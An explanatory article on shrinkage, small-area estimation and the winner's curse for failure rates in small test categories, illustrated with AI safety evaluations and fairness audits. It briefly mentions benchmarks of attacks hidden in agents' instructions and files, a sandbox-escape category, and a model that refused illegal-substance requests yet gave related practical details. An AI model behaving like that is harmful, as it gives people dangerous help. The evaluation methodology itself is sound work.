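# Shrinkage and small-area estimation of failure rates in sparse subgroups

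## Why are failure rates in small categories unreliable?

People who test a system often divide their test cases into categories to get a failure rate for each. A chatbot's tester, for example, may want to know how often it gives harmful help with weapons, fraud and self-harm, as well as overall. Some categories usually have only a handful of cases, so their observed rates can be far from the rates that more testing would show. Small-area estimation is the branch of survey statistics that deals with this problem. Its main tool is shrinkage, which moves a category's observed rate toward a value common to all the categories, and moves it further when the category has fewer cases.

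In a trial, the tester runs one test case once and grades the result as a pass or a failure. What counts as a failure depends on the test. In a safety test of a language model, it is usually a response that helps with the harm in the prompt. A category (also called a subgroup, stratum, domain or small area) is a part of the tested population for which the tester wants a separate failure rate. Its true rate is the share of trials that would fail if the category were tested without limit. Nobody can observe this rate, so the tester has to estimate it. The simplest method is the direct estimate, which divides failures by trials using only that category's data.

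The running example uses the invented results below, which cover 1,000 trials in ten categories. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Category | Trials | Failures | Direct estimate | Standard error, using the category's own rate | Standard error, if the true rate is 2.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
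| C | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| D | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| E | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| F | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| G | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3.3 |
| H | 20 | 2 | 10.0% | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| I | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5.2 |
| J | 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 17.9 | 7.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Category J has the highest observed failure rate, 20%, based on one failure in five trials. If that trial had passed, J's rate would be 0%, tied with G and I for the lowest. With five trials, the direct estimate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so it could not be near the overall rate of 2.8%, whatever J's true rate is.

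### How far chance can move a rate

Suppose that every trial in a category fails independently with the same probability p. The number of failures in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k trials fail. If the tester repeated the test many times, the direct estimates would average out to p, and their typical distance from p would be the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n).

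The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. If the true rate is 2.8%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points for A and 7.4 for J, and J's is more than twice the true rate. Reducing J's standard error to one point would take about 270 trials instead of five.

How surprising a rate is also depends on the size of the category. If all ten categories had a true rate of 2.8%, J would have at least one failure about 13% of the time, H would have two or more about 11% of the time, and F would have three or more about 10% of the time. J's 20% is therefore slightly weaker evidence against a shared rate of 2.8% than F's 7.5%, even though J has the highest observed rate. With ten categories, at least one is also quite likely to look bad by luck, so the highest observed rate tends to overstate that category's true rate.

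A tester does not know p, so they usually put the observed rate into the formula in its place. This fails badly when a category has no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard error is then exactly zero, so the error bar vanishes as if the tester were certain. This happens in rows G and I of the table, where the missing error bars result from the formula and don't indicate how safe those categories are.

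Category I's ten passes in ten trials don't rule out a high failure rate. The chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the true failure rate. That is 75% at the average rate of 2.8%, 35% at a rate of 10%, and still 11% at a rate of 20%. Exact intervals use this reasoning to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. Category A's 400 trials are much more informative, because a true rate of 10% would have produced about 40 failures and A had eight.

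More testing would make these rates more reliable, but testers often can't afford it because good cases need expert labour. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build. It covers 25 types of contract, so it has only about 20 contracts per type.

### From county surveys to test prompts

Official statisticians met this problem long before anyone tested language models. Ghosh (2019), in *Small Area Estimation*, traces local statistics back to eleventh-century England and seventeenth-century Canada, where they came from censuses or administrative records. A sample survey, however, can be large enough to describe a country and still reach very few people in any one county, and governments want county figures for planning and allocating funds. The US Congress, for instance, required a programme of local income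 and poverty estimates.

A 1953 book by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow describes an early American attempt to estimate the median number of radio stations that people heard during the day in each of more than 500 counties. Intensive interviews gave direct estimates for 85 county areas. A postal survey went to 1,000 families in each county, but only about 20% replied, so its answers were biased. The statisticians used the 85 areas to work out how the postal figures related to the interview figures, then applied that relation to the counties without interviews.

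Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, notes that the problem is a small sample from an area, whatever the area's own size, and that the "areas" may be social groups or types of industry. A category of prompts can be an area in this sense, though the variance formula may differ in one detail. A county has a finite number of households, N, so the variance for a survey of n households includes an extra factor, 1 − n/N, which falls to zero when the survey reaches all of them. A tester who treats prompts as draws from an unlimited supply leaves that factor out.

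Recent safety tests of language models have categories as small as the smallest in the running example. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 attacks on AI agents, hidden in the instructions and files that the agents rely on for a task, and sorts them into 30 categories. The largest categories have seven cases, and ten have only four, so one failure in any of those ten gives a rate of 25%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, uses 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories. Seven of these categories, including indiscriminate weapons, have exactly ten prompts each. Many of the prompts come from SORRY-Bench, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes as 440 prompts in 44 risk categories, an average of ten per category.

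Developers do not always report category sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists scores for eight categories of disallowed content to three decimal places, with no counts beside them. Each score is the share of responses that were not unsafe. The score for extremism fell from 1.000 with the previous model to 0.943, a change OpenAI did not find statistically significant. A slightly smaller drop for sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, was significant.

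The published scores, given to three decimal places, allow a guess at the size of the extremism set. OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. If each conversation counts once and the significance threshold was the usual 5%, a fall from a perfect score can miss significance only when there are five failures or fewer. An earlier model had scored 0.981 there. Under those assumptions, the only size that fits all the scores is 53 conversations, with one failure for the earlier model and three for the new one.

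### Separate rates or one pooled rate

The tester in the running example has two simple choices. They can report the ten direct estimates as they stand, or they can compute a pooled estimate from all the categories together (28/1,000, or 2.8%) and assign it to every category. Survey statisticians call the second kind of estimate synthetic, a term Ghosh credits to the US National Center for Health Statistics.

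The direct and pooled estimates err in different ways. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true rate. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. A direct estimate has no bias, but its variance, p(1 − p)/n, is large when n is small. The pooled estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point because it rests on 1,000 trials. Its bias is the gap between the overall rate and the category's true rate, and more testing in the same proportions will not reduce it.

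Mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate, puts both faults on one scale:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that J's true rate is 6% and that the pooled estimate averages 2.8%. The direct estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94/5, so its root mean squared error is 10.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate is too low by 3.2 points on average, but its variance is so small that its root mean squared error is also 3.2 points. So the pooled estimate, though biased, is on average much closer to J's true rate than the estimate from J's own data.

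If D also has a true rate of 6%, its direct estimate, based on 100 trials, has an error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the pooled estimate. At this true rate, the two errors are equal at about 54 trials. The closer a category's true rate is to the overall rate, the more trials its direct estimate needs to be more accurate than the pooled estimate.

The tester would have to know a category's bias to choose between the two estimates, but measuring that bias takes data that the category lacks. Pfeffermann writes that assessing this bias accurately enough for a single area is usually impossible. Survey statisticians therefore often take a weighted average of a direct and a synthetic estimate, and give the direct one more weight as the area's sample grows.

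Mean squared error is also a limited measure for safety testing, because it can be lower for an estimate that hides a high failure rate. If J's true rate were 20%, the root mean squared error would be 17.9 points for the direct estimate and 17.2 for the pooled one. Yet the pooled estimate would be close to 2.8% in nearly every repetition of the test, while the direct estimate would be above zero about two times in three. Someone looking for a dangerous category may reasonably prefer the direct estimate, even though it is noisier.

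### Dropping or merging the small categories

Another response is to report only the categories with enough trials. If the tester in the example drops every category with fewer than 30 trials, the report loses four of its ten categories (G, H, I and J), but the overall rate only moves from 2.8% to 2.7%. A reader who saw only the overall rate would be unlikely to notice the loss.

Unreliable rates in small categories matter because the number of test cases is a poor guide to the severity of a harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses ten core prompts per category. The other 60 prompts come from a pool of real user conversations in which hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation are the most common categories. Hate got 14 of these extra prompts and indiscriminate weapons got none, so a rule that dropped the smallest categories would remove weapons first.

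Merging small categories keeps their data but can hide which one has the problem. G, H, I and J together make an "other" category with three failures in 60 trials, or 5%. If J's true rate were 20% and the other three categories were at 2.8%, the merged category would average 4.2%. A tester would see a slightly raised rate but could not tell that J was the cause.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, reports mean unsafe rates for seven top-level categories under adversarial prompts. The highest rate was 23.59%, for "Other", a leftover category that names no particular harm. Sexual and vulgar content was just behind at 23.03%.

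Merging similar categories is easier to defend, and sometimes there is a good reason for it. OpenAI combined "harassment" with "hate" because the two sets overlapped. But merging similar categories can still hide a high failure rate in one of them. Jin and colleagues group their 30 categories into six risk domains of 25 to 27 cases. An agent that failed all four cases of escape from a sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and passed the other 22 in that domain would have a failure rate of 15% for the domain.

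Large samples don't remove the need for separate rates either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an overall harmless-response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The breakdown by area shows that most of the drop was in illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. The overall rates alone would also have been consistent with a slight decline in every area.

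## How much does the worst of many observed rates overstate the truth?

In the running example, category J has the highest observed failure rate, 20%. A tester could use that figure to estimate either J's true failure rate or the true failure rate of the worst category, which may not be J. On average, the highest observed rate is too high as an estimate of either, and the error is usually larger for the first.

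Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two targets for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that scores best. They call the error against the chosen version's true value the selective winner's curse, and the error against the truly best version's value the global winner's curse. The same definitions work for failure rates if "best" becomes "worst", and an identity connects them:

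highest observed rate − true rate of that category = (highest observed rate − highest true rate) + (highest true rate − true rate of that category)

The average of the left side over repeated tests is the selection bias of the worst category. The last bracket, which decision theorists call regret, is the gap in true rates between the truly worst category and the one the tester picked. It can't be negative, so the overstatement for the first target is at least as large as for the second. If all categories have the same true rate, the regret is zero and the two targets are the same.

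### Choosing a category after seeing its result

J's direct estimate would be unbiased if the tester had decided before the test to report J. The bias comes from picking J because of its result.

To see why, let v be the truly worst category. In every run of the test, the highest observed rate is at least as large as v's observed rate, because v is one of the candidates. Averaging both sides over many runs gives

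E[highest observed rate] ≥ E[observed rate of v] = true rate of v = highest true rate

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, extends the argument to the first target. The category with the highest observed rate has a true rate no higher than v's, so its observed rate must overstate its true rate on average too. Equality holds only if v has the highest observed rate, alone or tied, in every run.

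### Fifty categories with the same true rate

The inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Suppose a tester runs 20 trials in each of 50 categories, and every category has a true failure rate of 3%. If F(k − 1) is the binomial probability that one category has fewer than k failures, the probability that all 50 do is F(k − 1)⁵⁰, so the probability that at least one category reaches k failures is 1 − F(k − 1)⁵⁰.

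| Failures in 20 trials | Chance for one given category | Chance that at least one of 50 gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 45.6% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 12.0% | 99.8% |
| 3 or more | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.27% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.002% | 0.1% |

The last column sums to 2.79 failures, which is the expected highest count because a run whose highest count is three contributes to exactly three rows. This is 14.0% of 20 trials, so the highest observed rate is on average 11 percentage points too high and more than four times the true rate.

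The highest failure count in a run is most often three, which happens in 53% of runs. A tester who looked only at a category with three failures would find that a 3% rate produces three or more failures only 2.1% of the time, and might conclude that something was wrong with the category. If they then made a fix that did nothing and retested the category on fresh cases, its failure rate would average 3%, and the fix would appear to have worked.

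The next table gives the expected highest observed rate for other designs, again with a true rate of 3% everywhere.

| Trials per category | 10 categories | 50 categories | 200 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| 80 | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.3% |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of categories and shrinks faster with the number of trials in each. With 50 categories, increasing the trials in each from 20 to 80 cuts the overstatement from 11.0 percentage points to 5.0.

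The running example has categories of very different sizes, but the same method works with a separate binomial distribution for each. If all ten categories had a true rate of 2.8%, the highest observed rate would average about 9.5%, and it would be 20% or more in about 16% of runs.

### When one category really is worse

Now suppose 49 of the 50 categories have a true rate of 3% and one has a true rate of 15%, still with 20 trials each. The highest observed rate averages 17.8%, only 2.8 points above the highest true rate. But if the tester breaks ties at random, they pick the 15% category only about half the time. The true rate of the category they pick averages 8.9%, so the highest observed rate overstates it by an average of 8.9 points. The difference between the two errors, 6.1 points, is the average regret.

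The 17.8% reflects the worst category's true rate fairly well, but it is a poor estimate of the true rate in the category the tester would investigate. It isn't a safe upper limit for either. In about 14% of runs, no category has more than two failures, so the highest observed rate is 10% or less even though one category's true rate is 15%.

### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. It arises when they estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option's value should then fall short of its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They proposed Bayesian adjustments, a form of shrinkage, to correct this.

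In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error had made the disappointment seem to shrink too fast. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first published. Real differences between categories therefore reduce the disappointment less than the 2006 paper suggested.

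The older term, winner's curse, comes from competitive bidding. If several contractors estimate the cost of the same job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it. A blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), adds that the optimizer may still be choosing well, and that the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value. Similarly, in simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected estimates worked best for choosing the winner but were often poor estimates of its value. A tester might sensibly look into J first and still not report 20% as its failure rate.

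*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to leaderboards of language models. It defines the winner's curse as the expected difference between the top model's score and its own true score, which is the first of the two targets. It extends the definition to every position on the leaderboard and calls the result rank-induced bias. Among models with the same true score, those near the top look too good and those near the bottom look too bad. The lowest of many observed failure rates is likewise too low on average, so a tester should be as wary of the 0% in categories G and I as of the 20% in J.

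To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark and ranked the models again. They measured how far each new winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the difference down to match the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction was 0.9 points, larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

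All the models on a leaderboard face the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together and changes the ranking less. Smith and Winkler expected this kind of positive correlation to reduce the disappointment. Test categories, though, usually contain different prompts, so their sampling errors are closer to independent and correlation reduces the disappointment less.

#### A formula for the size of the bias

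Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for real differences. It assumes that the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions. Let s be the standard deviation of the true values, e the standard error of each estimate, and κ the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With independent errors, the selected estimate overstates its own true value by an average of

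κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

If the true values are all the same, the bias is κ · e. If they vary as much as the noise does (s = e), the bias is still 71% as large.

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test set. After many rounds with 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps come from repeated selection on the same items, so they don't directly test the formula for a single choice.

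Formulas that assume a normal distribution can understate the bias when failures are rare. With 50 identical categories, e is 3.8 points and κ is 2.25, so the formula gives a bias of 8.6 points. The exact bias is 11.0 points, because a binomial count with a low failure rate has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the rougher approximation √(2 ln K) in place of κ. In its simulations, the best candidate's reported score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50, less than the approximation predicts. The paper calls the approximation conservative for pass-or-fail scores. For the 50 categories here, however, it gives a bias of 10.7 points, slightly less than the true bias, so testers can't rely on it as an upper bound on the bias when failures are rare.

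All of this assumes that the estimates are unbiased before selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show what can happen when they aren't. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no method could raise employment above what random placement achieves. A common evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to fill in the outcomes of placements that never happened, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Choosing and evaluating on separate data doesn't reliably help, because the models' predictions can be biased. Similarly, if a grader wrongly marked safe answers as failures in one category, that category would tend to have the highest observed failure rate, and more trials with the same grader would not correct the error.

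### Measures of inequality between groups

Fairness researchers meet the same bias when they measure how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. They often reduce many group rates to one number, and several of the usual numbers depend directly on the highest or lowest rate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures:

- the difference between the highest and lowest rates
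- the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
- the variance of the rates
- the generalized entropy index, a measure of inequality from economics

In a simulation of 5,000 people divided into between five and 150 equal groups, all six measures overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear to treat people less equally by language than by age only because the data contained more languages (40) than age bands (15).

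Splitting a fixed number of trials into more categories raises the expected highest observed rate, even when the system stays the same. Suppose a tester has 1,000 trials and the true failure rate is 3% in every category. The expected highest observed rate is 5.8% with ten categories of 100 trials, 14.0% with 50 categories of 20, and 37.4% with 200 categories of five.

#### Subtracting the sampling variance

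The variance is the easiest of the six measures to correct, because its bias has an exact formula. Suppose that there are K groups and that group k has true rate μₖ and observed rate Yₖ, with independent errors of variance σₖ². Write μ̄ and Ȳ for the averages over the groups. The observed variance is

V = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) = (ΣYₖ² − KȲ²) / (K − 1)

Noise raises the average value of Yₖ² from μₖ² to μₖ² + σₖ². It also raises the average value of Ȳ², from μ̄² to μ̄² + Σσₖ²/K². Putting these into the formula gives

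E[V] = Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1) + Σσₖ² / K

The first term is the true variance between groups and the second is the average sampling variance. Lum and colleagues estimate the true variance by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance from V, and they set the result to zero if it is negative. They trace this estimator to a 1954 paper by William Cochran.

In the running example, the observed variance of the ten direct estimates is 37.6 squared percentage points (a standard deviation of 6.1 points). If the tester uses each category's own rate to estimate its sampling variance, the average sampling variance is 39.3. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives a negative estimate for the variance of the true rates. The tester therefore sets that estimate to zero, and the data provide no evidence of real differences between categories.

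That estimate of zero isn't very reliable. Most of the average sampling variance of 39.3 comes from J, whose sampling variance the tester has to estimate from five trials. If the tester instead uses the pooled rate of 2.8% for every category, the average sampling variance falls to 12.5 and the corrected estimate rises to 25.1, a standard deviation of 5.0 points. But if J's one failed trial had passed, the observed variance would have been 11.1 and the corrected estimate would be zero again, so with categories this small, one trial can decide whether the true rates appear to differ.

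#### Why the bootstrap brings the bias back

A tester would also want an interval around the corrected variance. The bootstrap is a common way to get one, and it treats the data as if they were the whole population. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from each group's results, with replacement, and recalculates the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval.

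The trouble is that the observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise, and resampling adds a second. For a group of n people with true rate μ, Lum and colleagues find that the sampling variance of a bootstrapped rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

For all but the smallest groups, the noise variance of a bootstrap result is nearly twice the ordinary sampling variance, μ(1 − μ)/n, so subtracting the ordinary variance removes only about half of the noise. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the full amount, using the resampled rates in place of μ.

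They tested the three versions on 100 groups with 5,000 people in total. Either each group had 50 people, or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. True performance was either 80% in every group or spread evenly across groups from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets.

| True performance | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
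|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly identical, neither of the first two intervals ever contained the correct value, zero, so an analyst using either one would have found inequality in every dataset.

The choice of method also mattered with real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult Income dataset, which has 1994 census records of 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared the true positive rate, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified, across racial groups and across age groups. Some groups in the test data were tiny, with the oldest age band holding 0.1% of the people. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both comparisons, which would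 suggest clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The data were therefore consistent with equal true positive rates across groups, though they did not establish that the rates were equal.

### Later work on small groups

Since 2022, some researchers have tried to improve the group estimates themselves. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a regression model to estimate performance for combinations of attributes, such as race and age. It reports considerably more accurate estimates than those made separately for each group, especially for small groups.

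Other papers test whether an apparent difference could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) introduces a test of whether a small group's score is meaningful or only reflects sampling variability. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) bases its fairness measures on hypothesis tests and finds that these measures encourage developers to collect more data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets a tolerance in advance and flags a group only if there is statistically significant evidence that its disparity exceeds that tolerance.

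Uncorrected gaps are still used. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, measured disparity as the gap between the most and least favoured groups, and tested whether adjusting a model's decision thresholds reduced it. The adjustment seemed to fail in five of 14 cases that started with a large gap. Each of those five results reversed when the analysis either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

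If a report focuses on the largest gap, its statistical test needs to account for the search that found that gap. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, notes that using the same trials to find the worst cases and to measure them inflates the result. Using separate trials for each step removes that inflation, but the result then describes the cases that a noisy test selected, which may not be the truly worst ones. Reynolds asks evaluators to say whether they are reporting on the selected cases or the truly worst ones.

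*KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing models that predict clinical risk, uses a permutation test for the largest gap in error rates between any two groups. The test shuffles the group labels among comparable patients 5,000 times and records the largest gap each time. The observed gap counts as evidence only if it is large compared with these shuffled gaps, each of which is also the largest across all pairs of groups. The 16% figure for the running example comes from a similar comparison that assumes a shared failure rate instead of shuffling labels. *KAISEN* flags groups below a minimum size as too small to test and warns that a lack of data is not evidence that no disparity exists.

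## How does shrinkage improve an estimate from a small category?

Survey statisticians use a weighted average of a direct and a pooled estimate, which is a form of shrinkage. The right weight depends on the number of trials and on how much the true rates differ between categories. If the true rates hardly differ, the other 995 trials in the running example are a better guide to category J than its own five. If the rates differ a lot, J's own results should count for more.

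### The weight in the normal model

The simplest version assumes normal distributions throughout. Each category's true rate θ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This distribution is called the prior, because it describes what the tester expects of a category before seeing its results, and τ² is the between-category variance. The direct estimate y then varies around θ with sampling variance σ². Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed y to give the posterior, which is the distribution of θ given the results. Its mean is

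posterior mean = w · y + (1 − w) · m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose that m is 2.8% and that the true rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With the standard errors for a 2.8% rate, the direct estimate gets a weight of 77% for A, 25% for F and 4% for J. Shrinkage raises A's estimate only from 2.0% to 2.2%, but it lowers F's from 7.5% to 4.0% and J's from 20% to 3.5%.

The posterior variance is w · σ², so shrinkage reduces the error more when w is smaller. J's typical error falls from 7.4 points to 1.5, while A's falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. These gains are averages over categories drawn from the prior, and they assume that the tester knows m and τ.

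### The James-Stein result

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce error without any assumption about where the true values come from. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, describe the result for k independent estimates Xᵢ, each normally distributed around its own true value θᵢ with a variance of one. If the analyst reports the estimates as they are, the total squared error averages k. The James-Stein rule moves each one toward a guess μᵢ, which the analyst can choose freely before seeing the data:

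μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) · (Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²

With three or more estimates, the expected total squared error of this rule is below k for every possible set of true values. It is at most

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²)

With ten estimates and perfect guesses, shrinkage reduces the total error from 10 to 2. If the true values typically lie one standard error from the guesses, the total error is at most 6.4. Very bad guesses remove nearly all of the gain, but the total error is still no larger on average than it would be without shrinkage.

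The factor (k − 2)/S follows from the normal model. When σ² is one, the correct weight on the guess is 1/(1 + τ²), and the average of (k − 2)/S over repeated samples exactly equals this weight. The rule therefore uses the spread of the estimates to determine how much to shrink them. This is empirical Bayes, in which the analyst estimates the prior from the same set of categories and then applies Bayes' rule to each one.

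Two changes make the rule more practical. If S is smaller than k − 2, the formula moves each estimate past its guess, so analysts use the guess itself. They also usually shrink toward the average of the estimates rather than a guess made in advance, which replaces k − 2 with k − 3 and requires at least four estimates.

The guarantee covers the total error, not the error in each estimate. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for a single estimate can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage, where k is the number of estimates, or 2.5 times with ten estimates. Total squared error also gives a mistake about weapons the same weight as a mistake of the same size about spam. A tester who cares much more about one category than the others may not want to reduce the total error at the risk of a larger error in that category. Statisticians were slow to adopt the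 method partly because they mistrusted this way of adding up errors.

### Eighteen baseball players and 36 cities

Statisticians also doubted that the gain would be worth the trouble. John Tukey said at a 1972 meeting that the gain would be no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris tested this on 18 baseball players, using their batting averages early in the 1970 season, when each had batted 45 times, to predict their averages over the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of a player's at bats (official turns at batting) that produce a hit, so it is a rate estimated from pass-or-fail trials.

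The 18 averages varied only slightly more than they would have by chance alone, so the James-Stein rule gave each player's own record a weight of 21% and the group average 79%.

| Player | First 45 at bats | James-Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
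| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale where each player's early average has a sampling variance of about one. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris write that this was the first and only baseball example they considered, so they did not choose it for its good result.

One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included on purpose because he was an unusually good hitter. His shrunken estimate of .290 was slightly further from his later average of .346 than his early average of .400 was. Shrinking every player toward one average assumes exchangeability, meaning that we have no prior reason to expect one player to do better than another. Anyone who had followed baseball knew that this was false for Clemente.

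All the players had the same number of at bats, so the rule moved their estimates by the same proportion and left their order unchanged. The amount of data varied in Efron and Morris's second example, which estimated rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador from the blood samples of 5,171 people. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced this to 3.5%, and the city dropped from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points, and it moved into first place at 19%. Category J is similar to the city that dropped to twelfth.

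### Shrinking failure counts

The normal model fits small failure counts badly. J's direct estimate can only take six values, and a normal prior with a mean near 3% gives some probability to negative failure rates. The beta-binomial model avoids both problems by keeping the binomial distribution for the number of failures and using a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, as the prior for the true rates.

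A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a true rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. If a category has y failures in n trials, the probability of that result is proportional to pʸ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

pᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹

This is another beta density, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the posterior mean is (y + a)/(n + a + b). The sum a + b is the prior strength, and a is the strength multiplied by the prior mean. In words,

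estimate = (failures + strength × prior mean) / (trials + strength)

The prior has the same effect as adding imaginary trials to each category. A prior with a mean of 3% and a strength of 50 adds 50 trials containing 1.5 failures.

| Category | Failures / trials | Direct estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| B | 6 / 200 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| C | 3 / 150 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
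| D | 4 / 100 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| E | 1 / 50 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| F | 3 / 40 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| G | 0 / 25 | 0% | 2.0% |
| H | 2 / 20 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| I | 0 / 10 | 0% | 2.5% |
| J | 1 / 5 | 20.0% | 4.5% |

J is no longer the worst category, because there is more evidence that F and H have raised rates, and they tie at 5.0%. Neither G nor I had any failures, but G's 25 passes lower its estimate from 3% to 2.0%, while I's ten passes lower it only to 2.5%.

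The formula gives a category's own data a weight of n/(n + strength), where n is the number of trials in the category. When n equals the strength, the category's own results count as much as the prior. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use a weight of the same form in a fairness measure based on how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are for groups such as Black women. They pull the stability scores of small groups toward the overall mean, with an adjustable parameter, λ, as the strength.

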